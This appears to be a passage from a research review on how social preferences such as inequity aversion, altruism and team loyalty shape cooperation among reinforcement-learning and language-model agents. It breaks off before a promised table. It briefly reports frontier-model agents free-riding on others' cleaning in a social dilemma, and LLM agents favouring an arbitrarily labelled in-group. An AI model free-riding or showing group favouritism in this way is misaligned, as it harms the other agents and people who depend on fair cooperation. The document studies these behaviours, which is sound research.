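*Transcending to Notions* (Sama, Deshmukh and Srinivasa, 2024) extends the model to causes and values by defining each as a set of weights on things an agent can measure. The agents travel repeatedly between the same two places, each time choosing a taxi, which costs 300, or a bus, which costs 20. The table shows the weights for four values, which Sama and colleagues call notions.

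| Notion | Cost | Time | Crowding | Carbon per passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frugalism | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Idealism | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Individualism | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pragmatism | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

An agent's own weights are an average of these rows, in which each notion counts in proportion to γ^d. For example, an agent that identifies only with frugalism and idealism, and equally with both, puts a weight of 0.35 on cost, 0.35 on carbon and 0.15 each on time and crowding. Only idealism, which stands for environmentalism here, gives any weight to carbon, a harm that falls mainly on other people. An agent equally close to all four notions puts a weight of 0.175 on carbon.

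Sama and colleagues simulated 500 agents with γ = 0.8 and random initial distances to the notions. Agents also gained some utility from making the same choice as their neighbours. *Social Identities and Responsible Agency* (2024), a shorter version of the study, reports that each agent had about ten neighbours. About two thirds of the agents settled on taxis. Taxi users identified most with individualism and bus users with frugalism, but the two groups were about equally close to idealism, so an agent's identification with the environment did little to predict how it travelled.

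The final share of bus users also changed when Sama and colleagues started agents closer to one notion, so they warn that no single policy will suit every population. A stronger tendency to conform turned weak preferences into lopsided majorities. This happened more readily when the population leaned towards frugalism or individualism than towards idealism or pragmatism.

These results follow from the designers' assumptions, since Sama and colleagues chose the weights and did not compare the simulated choices with those of real travellers. The rule for changing identities is also questionable. Agents move closer to a notion when their recent trips score well by its weights and further away when they score badly, so an environmentalist who keeps taking taxis can resolve the conflict by caring less about the environment. Deshmukh and Srinivasa had originally distinguished identification from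 a "rational association", which lasts only as long as it serves the agent's interests, and a cause that an agent abandons when its trips score badly is closer to a rational association.

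## Reinforcement learning with rewards that include other agents

The agents in the packet network could calculate what each choice was worth because their designers had given them the payoffs. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn this by trial and error. Whether a social term in its reward leads it to cooperate depends on both the preference and whether the agent discovers a way to satisfy it.

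### Adding a social term to the reward

In a game with many steps, a single step shows little about who is doing well, since one agent may earn something now and another a moment later. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore kept a running score of each agent's recent rewards:

score now = γλ × previous score + reward now

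Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. At each step, the agent learns from its own reward minus Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for being behind (α) and ahead (β). These penalties are calculated from the scores and averaged over the other agents.

If γλ is 0.9, an agent that eats an apple worth 1 in every step builds up a score of nearly 10. If the others have eaten nothing and β is 0.05, the agent loses about 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in each step, so an apple is worth half as much to it as to a selfish agent. The penalty recurs in every step while the gap lasts, so the weights are not comparable with those estimated from people in one-shot games. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with β = 0.05 and α = 5.

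Other preferences can use the same scores. An altruist, for example, adds w times the others' average score to its own reward.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Most of this research uses two small grid worlds. A few agents, often five, move around for 1,000 steps and receive a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Each agent can also fire a beam that reduces its own reward by 1 and the reward of any agent it hits by 50.

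In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste collects in a river. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. An agent has to leave the field to remove waste, and it earns nothing for doing so. Each agent does best by staying in the field to eat while others clean, but if they all stay, the apples eventually run out.

In Harvest, apples grow only near other apples. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing an apple at each step if at least three apples are close by, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one and no chance if there are none. An agent that eats the last apple in an area gets a reward of 1 immediately, but no apples grow there again.

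Selfish learners do badly in both worlds. McKee and colleagues report that their agents began by firing the beam so often that the collective return was negative. The agents soon stopped, but they did not learn to clean the river or spare the last apples. The harm from eating a last apple appears much later, after many other events, so a learner has trouble connecting the two. An agent that holds back also gains little if its neighbour eats the apple instead.

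However, a harvest can last without the agents showing restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on a version of Harvest in which the beam temporarily removes its target from the game. The selfish agents eventually learned to remove one another, and the apples regrew because fewer agents were left to eat them.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested much more capable systems, current frontier models, in open-ended versions of Cleanup and Harvest. None fully resolved either dilemma, and one agent reasoned that it could rely on the others to clean while it harvested.

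### One caring agent in a stag hunt

The earliest of these studies concerned an easier problem, in which each agent already does best by cooperating if the other cooperates. In a stag hunt, two agents each choose to hunt or to forage. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses payoffs in which both agents get 2 if they hunt together, and an agent that forages gets 1 whatever the other does. Hunting alone is dangerous, so suppose it pays −2.

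A selfish agent then hunts only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is at least 3/4. For an agent that weighs both payoffs equally, the threshold falls to 3/8, because foraging might leave its partner to hunt the stag alone. The partner becomes more willing to hunt each time it sees the agent hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either agent care more about the other widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting. In their simulations of pairs, one prosocial agent worked almost as well as two. A designer who cares only about one agent's material payoff can therefore have a reason to make that agent care about its partner.

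The effect was less reliable in groups of five. Making one agent prosocial helped greatly if it was the centre of a star-shaped network, but did little if everyone was connected to everyone else. In another game, each agent chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial. If everyone makes an effort of 1, an agent that raises its effort to 2 lowers its own reward without helping anyone, so caring about the others gives it no reason to do so.

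Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents in simple video games, where success depended on what the agents happened to try. In one game, either agent could pick a young plant for 1 point, or wait and pick it ripe, which gave both agents 2 points. Agents wandering at random often came across ripe plants, so a single patient agent could teach its partner to wait. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent, and both agents had to step on it at the same moment to catch it. The agent being chased usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it, even if that agent was prosocial, so having one prosocial agent helped little.

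### Disliking being ahead and disliking being behind

Hughes and colleagues tested the two halves of inequity aversion separately, and found that each worked mainly in one of the two worlds.

In Cleanup, agents that disliked being ahead of the others learned to cooperate. In groups of five such agents, two came to clean large amounts of waste regularly. An agent that has eaten more than the others can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for them, and agents learn this quickly by trial and error. Disliking being behind did not help. It can lead an agent to fine free-riders, but fining them does not make cleaning more attractive.

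In Harvest, a dislike of being ahead helped only slightly, but a dislike of being behind helped a great deal, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined others as soon as they took too many apples, so they could learn from the fines. The agents ate many more apples per episode but lost a large part of the gain to fines. Hughes and colleagues point out that groups of people in laboratory experiments also waste resources on punishment.

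Delaying the social penalties made the benefits disappear, which suggests that the penalties help by warning an agent early. A selfish learner has to discover that eating too much leads to hunger hundreds of steps later, whereas an inequity-averse one receives a penalty almost at once. The weights in one-shot games cannot work this way, because those games have no delay between actions and their consequences.

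### Altruists who leave the apples to others

McKee and colleagues instead gave each agent a target angle, as described in the first section, and calculated its reward as follows:

angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

learning reward = own reward − strength × |target angle − angle|

If an agent has received a reward of 2 and the others have received 6 on average, the angle is 71.6 degrees. An agent with a target of 90 degrees could move closer to it by eating less or by helping the others eat more.

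They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. In uniform populations every agent had the same target, while in mixed populations the targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation between 5.6 and 11.3 degrees. The Harvest world consisted of separate patches of apples. In the table, an equality of 1 means all agents received the same amount, and 0 means one agent received everything.

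| Population and target | Harvest: collective return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 degrees | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45 degrees | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90 degrees | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45 degrees | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60 degrees | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
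| Mixed, average 75 degrees | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations with a target of 45 degrees collected almost nothing in Cleanup, since going hungry together is also an equal split.

The uniform altruists collected much more reward, but a few of them received most of it. An agent with a target of 90 degrees meets that target only when its own reward is negligible next to the others'. The agents cannot all do this at once, because their help benefits no one unless some agent eats the apples. Most of the agents therefore cleaned or held back, and a small number specialised in eating. The helpers also did the same work whichever agents they met. At 75 degrees, an agent aims for the others to receive about 3.7 times as much as it does. The agents cannot all meet this target together either, but each has a reason to eat some apples.

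McKee and colleagues credit the success of the mixed populations to their diversity, but the comparison does not establish this. They tested both kinds of population at only one average, 45 degrees, where neither did well in Cleanup and the mixed one collected 15% more in Harvest. They did not train a uniform population at 75 degrees, so the 1,939 apples may be due to milder altruism rather than the mixture. However, they chose the strength of the social term by testing uniform altruists, which should have favoured the uniform populations.

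The targets did affect how individual agents behaved. In two of the mixed populations with an average target of 75 degrees, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste and set off for the river while they could still see apples. In Harvest, they left more of the last apples in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which reduced the pressure on each patch.

### Combining altruism with fairness

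If altruism gets the work done but leaves some agents with nothing, a designer might add a concern for equality. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, did this with one formula:

utility = (s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight s measures selfishness. With ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ favour equal outcomes. For example, when s is 0.5, a split of 8 and 0 is worth 4 with ρ = 1, the same as a split of 4 and 4, but only 2 with ρ = 0.5. Wei and colleagues applied the formula to the rewards that followed an action rather than those that preceded it.

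In the main test, two agents played Cleanup with a cleaning action that failed half the time. With s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs, and together they collected about 310 apples per episode. Two agents that each received the average of both rewards cleaned nearly as often in total but collected only 180 apples. In all ten of their runs, one agent did the cleaning while the other ate. Two inequity-averse agents collected 140 apples.

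Varying one setting at a time showed the separate effects of altruism and the preference for equality. In Cleanup, stronger altruism increased cleaning, but at the extreme the agents divided both the apples and the work very unequally, as the uniform altruists had. A stronger preference for equality spread the work more evenly but hardly changed the total. In Harvest, altruism prevented overeating and the preference for equality did little, perhaps because two selfish agents already shared the apples almost equally as they destroyed the supply. The comparison with other methods in Harvest used a single random seed, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison in Cleanup.

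*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* combines the concerns by adding up the logarithms of payoffs, so that an extra unit counts for more when it goes to an agent that has little. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, if an exploited cooperator got 1 instead of 0, an ordinary altruist would cooperate with a cooperator when w is at least 0.8. With logarithms, the threshold is log(10/6)/log(6/1), or about 0.29. But this threshold depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff would raise it to 0.60, although the gains and losses from each choice would stay the same. A designer who uses this formula therefore has to decide which outcome counts as zero.

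### Estimating what others receive

All the learners so far could read one another's rewards, which agents built by different companies would have no reason to disclose. Mohamed and colleagues replaced this information with estimates. Their agents learn as follows:

1. During training, an agent receives the others' observations and actions but only its own rewards.
2. It learns to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next.
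3. It applies the same prediction to another agent's experience, which gives the reward it would have received in that agent's place.
4. It adds these estimates up into running scores. It can also add a look-ahead, which is its estimate of what the other agent is about to earn.
5. It uses the scores in a social term. The term goes either into the reward or directly into the rule that makes each action more or less likely.

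The look-ahead matters because an agent that has just cleaned the river seems badly off, even though apples will soon grow for it. The table shows results from Cleanup with five agents, averaged over eight runs.

| Preference | Information about others' rewards | Collective return | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | none | 248 | 5 |
| Altruistic | true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Altruistic | estimates, used in the action rule | 1,286 | 83 |
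| Inequity-averse | true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse | estimates with look-ahead, used in the reward | 1,353 | 252 |

The altruists that saw true rewards collected the most apples, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. The inequity-averse agents that used estimates each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

Agents that used estimated rewards did better than agents that used true rewards, probably because of the look-ahead. It doubled the collective return of the inequity-averse agents that used estimates, and the agents in the table with true rewards did not have it. Without the look-ahead, an agent that eats while another cleans appears to be far ahead. Strong penalties then made the agents with true rewards stop eating altogether, so Mohamed and colleagues had to choose weak penalties for them.

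In a Harvest world with seven agents, true rewards were more useful. Selfish agents collected 211 apples, altruists with estimates 416 and altruists with true rewards 657, though one agent took about 560 of the 657. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended at −1,935 because they fined one another heavily. In the earlier experiments with five agents, the same dislike of being behind had preserved the apples. Mohamed and colleagues also ran a control in which agents had no information about others and only rescaled their own rewards. These agents collected 302 apples, and the poorest of them did better than the poorest agent in any other group. A fairly equal result in this world is therefore weak evidence that the agents care about one another.

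The third world, Escape Room, tests who takes a loss for the group's benefit. In a group of five, agents at the door can leave if at least three others pull a lever in the same step. Each agent that pulls loses 1 and each agent at the door gains 10, so the best possible total is 20 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Several kinds of caring agents reached 17 with estimates alone, but in every episode the same three agents pulled the lever and the same two left.

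To share this burden, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of estimated past returns and reduced its gains when it had been ahead. All five agents then left some of the time, and even the worst-off gained on average, but the group's total fell by about a quarter. The agents had not learned to take turns. Each pulled the lever on the first step about 35% of the time, independently of the others, so exactly three pulled it only 18% of the time. Giving them a shared and accurate record barely helped. Like the two cars that each gave way, they had no rule for whose turn it was.

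The estimates also depend on a lot of other information. In the experiments above, every agent saw the whole map. When each could see only its own surroundings, as is usual in these worlds, the inequity-averse agents that had shared the work well in Cleanup collected nothing. Their reward estimates were still accurate, but their look-ahead was inaccurate for situations in parts of the map they could not see. The altruists that used estimates in the action rule still collected about 1,280 apples.

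Finally, the method assumes that others value things as the agent does. In one test, two of the five agents received a reward of 2 for each apple, and the other three received 1. The agents that valued apples more did not get a larger share, even when every agent could see the true rewards. The test therefore does not show whether the assumption causes these agents to make mistakes.

### When equality rewards the wrong behaviour

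A preference for equal rewards can backfire when agents differ in what they can earn. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents in a Harvest world where apples were worth 0.5 to five agents and 1.5 to the other five. The low earners would fall behind even if everyone behaved the same way.

Inequity-averse low earners received such large penalties that they stopped moving, and the high earners ate the remaining apples. Low earners with a target angle of 45 degrees attacked the high earners with their beams, which here removed an agent from play for 25 steps. The attacks brought the rewards closer together, so the social term encouraged them even when the high earners had done nothing wrong.

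Demir and colleagues address this by measuring each agent's recent rewards on a scale from the lowest to the highest it has had so far. In their example, one of two prisoners gets five extra years in any outcome because of an earlier conviction. Judged by sentence length alone, the repeat offender looks exploited even after betraying a cooperative partner, but comparing each sentence with the range that prisoner faced shows who betrayed whom. With this change, and with agents exchanging estimates only when they could see each other, both types of agent cooperated in Harvest and the targeted attacks stopped.

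The new scale detects defection better but hides disadvantage. A low earner at the top of its range counts as doing as well as a high earner at the top of a range three times as large. A designer who wants agents to help the worst-off would need the raw comparison and some way to stop it from rewarding attacks.

### Who sets the weights, and who has to have them

Researchers set the preferences of all these agents. Hughes and colleagues searched for the values of α and β that worked best, and McKee and colleagues picked a different preference strength for each world. In the five-agent version of Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues compared 108 combinations of learner and settings, then reran the selected ones with fresh random seeds. A learner that saw true rewards came out ahead when they selected for the highest collective return, but one that used estimates did when the measure also counted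 equality. How well a preference does in these studies therefore depends partly on what the designer chooses to measure, and the selected weights may not suit a world where they can't be tested beforehand.

Hughes and colleagues object to training all the agents in a large group on the total of everyone's rewards, even when a designer can measure it. They argue that the total depends mostly on what others do, so an agent cannot tell whether its own action helped, and some agents stop contributing. Reward terms that give less weight to others have the same weakness. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that adding others' rewards slows learning when an agent has little influence on those rewards, and Wei and colleagues report the same problem with their method.

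Most of the successful groups consisted entirely of agents with a social preference, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but hard when the agents have different owners. In Cleanup, a group needed a large proportion of agents whose reward fell when they were ahead of others, because selfish agents could exploit them if there were only a few. In Harvest, one agent whose reward fell when it was behind could discipline the other four. In a stag hunt, one prosocial agent could lead its partner to the best outcome for both, but Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that such an agent does worse than a selfish one if its partner is slow to adapt. An owner who expected to meet selfish agents in a world like Cleanup would therefore have little reason to install the preference that is best for the group.

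## Reinforcement learning in teams and with uncertain loyalties

A company that owns several agents can make them care about one another and nobody else. Experiments on this arrangement usually train every agent on its team's average reward, which gives each team-mate a weight of w = 1 and each outsider a weight of 0. These are the same weights that made the groups in the contest model waste so much effort, but in most of the experiments the teams are not fighting over anything.

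### Teams that share their rewards

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, trained 30 agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where an agent that cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains b. Each agent met partners from randomly chosen teams and saw which team a partner belonged to, but not who it was or how it had behaved. In a single round, a team gains b − 1 when a member cooperates with a team-mate and loses 1 when a member cooperates with an outsider.

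With five teams of six and b = 2, the agents learned to cooperate with teammates and defect against outsiders. With b = 5, they cooperated with outsiders too. When b was 5 or 10, agents in every division into teams of two or more earned about as much as agents in a single team of 30.

Radke and colleagues regard this as a cooperative convention that spread beyond the team. The agents may instead have failed to learn that defecting against outsiders raises their reward. In a team of six, each such defection raises the shared average reward by only a sixth of a point. The other members' games also affect that average, and more so when b is large. If this is the explanation, better learners might be less generous to outsiders.

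In Cleanup, where someone has to clean a river before apples will grow, six agents collected more apples when split into two teams of three or three teams of two than when they formed a single team. The split groups usually ended up with two of the six agents cleaning and four eating, while the single team usually had four cleaning and two eating. With three teams of two, one team tended to do no cleaning and rely on the other two teams to do it.

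The study reports high equality, but it measures rewards after sharing. By that measure, a single team is always perfectly equal, even when four members spend their time cleaning and eat few apples. The sharing exists only in the learning signal, so it does not give the cleaners any apples.

### Mixing self, team and everyone

In a follow-up, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, let agents divide their concern among three levels. They call the mixture a credo:

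utility = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × population average

The three weights sum to one. The study tested 21 mixtures in Cleanup with three teams of two. The table gives the average reward for four mixtures and the altruism weights that the formula implies.

| Self, team, everyone | w on team-mate | w on each outsider | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 230 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 306 |
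| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 299 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 250 |

Five mixtures beat full sharing by about 30% or more. One is in the second row, and the other four put a weight of at least 0.6 on the team. The second row lowers w from 1 to 0.4, because an agent's own reward also counts in the population average, although Radke and colleagues describe this row as slight self-interest.

Full sharing did worse because of how the agents learned. With w = 1, all six agents get the most reward when the total is largest, so two cleaners and four eaters would be best for each of them. But under full sharing, an agent gets a sixth of a point for every apple, whoever eats it. The four cleaners received a steady reward from the apples the two eaters ate and had little reason to try eating. In the second row, an agent gets a third of a point for each apple it eats, which makes the benefit of eating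 easier to discover.

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, attribute the advantage of small teams to two opposing effects. A team-mate's reward can show an agent that an unrewarded task such as cleaning is useful, and this happens more often in a larger team. But as a team grows, its average reward depends less on what any one member does. In a simple test where one agent had to flip a switch before others could collect a reward, a lone agent achieved 25% of the best possible result and a pair 67%, with diminishing returns for larger teams.

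In Cleanup, teams of two and four did best. In a team of six, two agents wasted effort by cleaning the same stretch of river. These tests had only one team at a time, so a larger team also put more agents on the same map, which could itself lower the average reward. The earlier experiments always had six agents, so they avoid this problem.

Full sharing worked well in the credo study's Prisoner's Dilemma, where 25 agents chose directly between cooperating and defecting, but it was fragile. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and a weight of 0.2 on self, agents cooperated more when the other 0.8 went to their team of five than when it went to everyone. The altruism weights may explain this, since an agent gains by cooperating when w is above 1/5. Spreading 0.8 over all 25 agents gives each of the others w = 0.14, while spreading it over five gives each team-mate w = 0.44.

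A designer may not know the best mixture in advance. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) gives each agent a second learning process that adjusts its credo. Agents that started with a poor mixture moved to a better one and achieved a better result for the population.

### Loyalty that varies by degree

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) replaced the division of teams into insiders and outsiders with degrees of relatedness. They gave each agent a string of six artificial genes and set w to the share of genes that two agents had in common. They trained 64 agents, one for each possible string, and let each learn a separate response to every other agent. The agents came to cooperate with those for which w exceeded the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit, a condition biologists call Hamilton's rule, and to defect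 against the rest.

This kind of loyalty does not have to divide agents into separate camps. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and agent A shares three genes with B and three with C, but B and C share none with each other. A cooperates with both, while B and C defect against each other.

The result also matters for interpreting the experiment with middle groups, in which people seemed to need some minimum overlap before they treated a group differently from outsiders. When each choice is yes or no, a gradual decline in concern can produce a sharp change in behaviour, so such a threshold is weak evidence against models of gradual concern.

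### Training with hidden loyalties

Apart from the agents that adjusted their own credo, all these learners had fixed preferences. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, changed the preferences in every episode and partly hid them:

1. The program divides the agents at random into groups, some of which may contain a single agent.
2. Within each group, it gives every member random weights on its own and the others' rewards, scaled to sum to one. Outsiders get a weight of zero.
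3. Each agent sees a noisy version of the weights and knows how unreliable each number is. The amount of noise differs from agent to agent.
4. The agents play one episode with these weights, and the program then draws new ones.
5. In the tests, every agent is selfish again and sees accurate information about everyone's weights.

The idea is that an agent unsure whether its partner is a friend has to watch what the partner does. In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. An agent that exploits a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets −2. An agent gains utility by cooperating in a single round if w is above 1/2, and the procedure gives it a weight that high in about three episodes out of eight. During training, it therefore meets some partners that want to cooperate and some that do not.

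After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9, which was high enough for selfish agents to sustain cooperation by threatening to defect. Agents trained only on their own rewards still always defected. Agents trained with random weights learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, even in the selfish test. They also defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they had learned to reciprocate rather than cooperate unconditionally.

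The hidden information affected whether agents cooperated. When all agents saw the same noisy numbers, they ended up always defecting. When the groups shared rewards equally and there was no noise, reciprocity never appeared. Baker also found it important for agents to sometimes play against older versions of themselves. In Cleanup and Harvest, however, random weights produced cooperation with or without the noise.

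Further tests examined whether agents responded to reputation. In one, an agent watched others play and then met one of them for the first time in the last round. It usually defected against a program that had always defected and cooperated with one that had always cooperated. In a harder test, the agent first played with a cooperative partner and then chose how to treat that partner and a known defector. It favoured the partner, but far from reliably.

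To test whether agents would form teams, Baker had five agents each choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that chose each other each gained 2. An agent whose choice was not returned lost 2, and the agent it had chosen gained 1. Selfishly trained agents formed no pairs and earned nothing, while those trained with random weights formed pairs that usually lasted almost the whole episode.

### What happens to outsiders

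Baker's last environment, Oasis, had enough food for two of its three agents. Agents could attack one another, and an agent that ran out of health lost 100 points and had to wait before returning. Selfishly trained agents died about equally often. After training with random weights, two agents often kept the third away from the food, and a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode.

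Average reward rose and total deaths fell, but an agent whose share of the deaths rises from a third to 90% dies less often only if the total falls by at least 63%. The training weights on other agents' rewards were never negative, so the agents learned to exclude an outsider without ever preferring to harm one. The shortage of food made some exclusion likely, and Baker calls the results preliminary.

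No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how sharing rewards within teams of learning agents affects outsiders when the teams fight over something and both could gain from restraint. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) trains large teams for a simulated battle in which one side is rewarded when its members reach a target alive. The other side loses the same amount, so one team's success harms the other by definition. According to *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), most test environments for learning agents have been either fully cooperative or strictly competitive, which may help explain the gap.

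*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) reports rare killings in a simulated society of language model agents, but selfish agents committed them because they saw one another as threats. The killings therefore don't test whether groups of five loyal agents fight five times as hard as selfish ones, as the contest model predicts, and that prediction remains untested in learning agents.

### Selecting rewards by the group's success

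A designer can also use evolutionary selection to shape what agents care about. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) gave each agent an extra reward, which a small neural network computed from all the players' recent rewards. The agents learned how to act during their games, while selection slowly changed these reward networks.

When each agent had its own network and selection depended on its own earnings, the networks made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. Two changes led to cooperation:

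- **Matching:** Cooperative agents played mostly with other cooperative agents. This worked only when agents also had reward networks, and it required an honest measure of cooperativeness, such as how much an agent had recently cleaned.
- **Sharing:** All five players in a game used the same reward network, and selection favoured networks whose groups earned the most in total. The players' strategies still competed on individual earnings.

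Players with a shared network did about as well as players with the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand. Sharing a network resembles an extreme form of assortative matching, because every player meets only others with its own preferences, so selfish players have no generous ones to exploit.

This is selection between groups without war, since the groups never meet and each lasts only one game. But someone has to install the same network in every player, and separate owners might refuse.

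The selected preferences also differed between the two worlds. Finding others' rewards rewarding was enough in Cleanup, but agents in Harvest seemed to need a more complex response that discouraged overeating.

### Inferring altruism from behaviour

Villin and Dimitrakakis infer how much an unfamiliar agent cares about others. They assume that each agent puts a single weight w on the average reward of everyone else in its group, and that agents know one another's rewards and act almost optimally.

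Suppose a cook keeps passing onions to a colleague who likes making soup. The cook may be kind or may just enjoy passing onions. If the cook stops when working with someone who dislikes soup, kindness is the better explanation. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing every agent in two groups is enough to identify w exactly if the groups respond differently enough to what the agent does. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of how the agents behave.

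The paper's best method for limited data first estimates each agent's strategy, then looks for rewards and altruism weights that would make that strategy nearly optimal. In tests on random three-player games with true weights between −5 and 5, its squared error was 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with one, on a scale where random guessing has an error of 1. Two existing methods, which used one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313. If random guesses are drawn from the whole range, 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 in the altruism weight.

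A second test used a simulated kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs who worked two at a time. The researchers inferred what each chef wanted, then replaced one chef with an AI partner whose altruism they varied. When the partner used estimates from all three pairs, it behaved almost as if it knew the chefs' true rewards. When it used estimates from one of the existing methods, making it more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes did harm, because it was wrong about what the chef wanted.

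In both tests, the simulated agents followed the model that the method assumes, so the accuracy may not carry over to people or to agents with other preferences. Favouritism is a particular problem for a method that allows only one w. If the cook passes onions to one colleague but not to another, although both like making soup, the method may infer that the second colleague dislikes soup, or estimate a moderate w that describes neither relationship. If the colleagues' own behaviour shows that both like soup, the poor fit might reveal the favouritism.

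Giving the cook a separate weight for each colleague would remove this restriction, but the proof would no longer apply, because it relies on w being the same in both groups. With four agents, there would be 12 weights to estimate instead of four. In the kitchen, each pair works together in only one group, so the weight that one chef puts on another could not be checked in a second group.

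## Language model agents and labelled groups

A developer can assign a language model agent to a group with one sentence in its prompt, such as "You belong to the Blue team." Researchers have adapted Tajfel's minimal group experiments in this way, and their results seem to conflict. A meaningless label produces strong favouritism in some studies and has very little effect in others. Much of the conflict arises because the studies differ in whether the agent had to give something up to favour its group, and in what it had already seen the groups do.

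### Labels with and without a cost

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated these influences in about 4,400 small societies of agents, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. A typical society has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. The experiment runs as follows:

1. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between two others, one from each group.
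2. A log records what each agent gave and received, from whom, and which group everyone belongs to. After ten rounds, each agent has about thirty entries.
3. Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions about dividing ten points between an in-group and an out-group candidate. It has no memory of its earlier decisions in the series.
4. These decisions come in matched pairs that differ in one respect only, such as whether the agent can see the log or the candidates' group labels.

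Favouritism is the in-group candidate's points minus the out-group candidate's points. The label effect is the change in favouritism when an agent without a log can see the candidates' groups. The history effect is the change in favouritism when an agent that can see the groups also has a log.

Chen ran the decisions in two versions. In the free version, the agent divides all ten points among the candidates, as in every published minimal group test on language models that Chen could find. In the costly version, the agent can also keep points for itself. The table gives results for seven of the eighteen models.

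| Model | Label effect, free version | Label effect, costly version | History effect, costly version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points in the free version. The median effect among these twelve fell from about 6 points to about 2 when agents could keep points. When they could keep points, the history effect was between 3.5 and 8 points on eleven models, and it also applied to newcomers whom the agent knew only by their group. History usually added little in the free version, because agents already gave most of the points to the in-group based on the label alone.

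The label effect falls partly because an agent that keeps points has fewer to divide unequally. In one test of the prompt's wording, agents kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. If they would have treated the candidates alike without labels, they gave about 4.3 points to the in-group and 1.7 to the out-group, so the in-group got 72% of what they gave away. On the same assumption, the label effect of 6.23 in the free version means a split of about 8.1 to 1.9, or 81% to the in-group. The label's influence therefore falls much less when measured as a share of the points given away than when measured in points.

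The history effect has a similar problem. Agents without a log kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, while on most models those with a log kept at most 2.8. A log could therefore widen the gap between the candidates just by making agents more generous.

These agents' generosity is a sign that they are not weighing payoffs. They lose one point for each point the recipient gains, so an agent maximising own + w × other would keep everything unless w was above 1, which is higher than Charness and Rabin's average estimates for people. But a language model has no use for points, and a loss in this experiment is only a number in a prompt. Changing the amount at stake from 4 coins to 100 did not change GPT-4.1 mini's results per ten points.

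### Histories written by the experimenter

Chen's strongest evidence comes from replacing the real log with a scripted one. In the table, a positive number means that agents favoured their own group. Agents could not see the labels when deciding, but they could look up the candidates' groups in the log.

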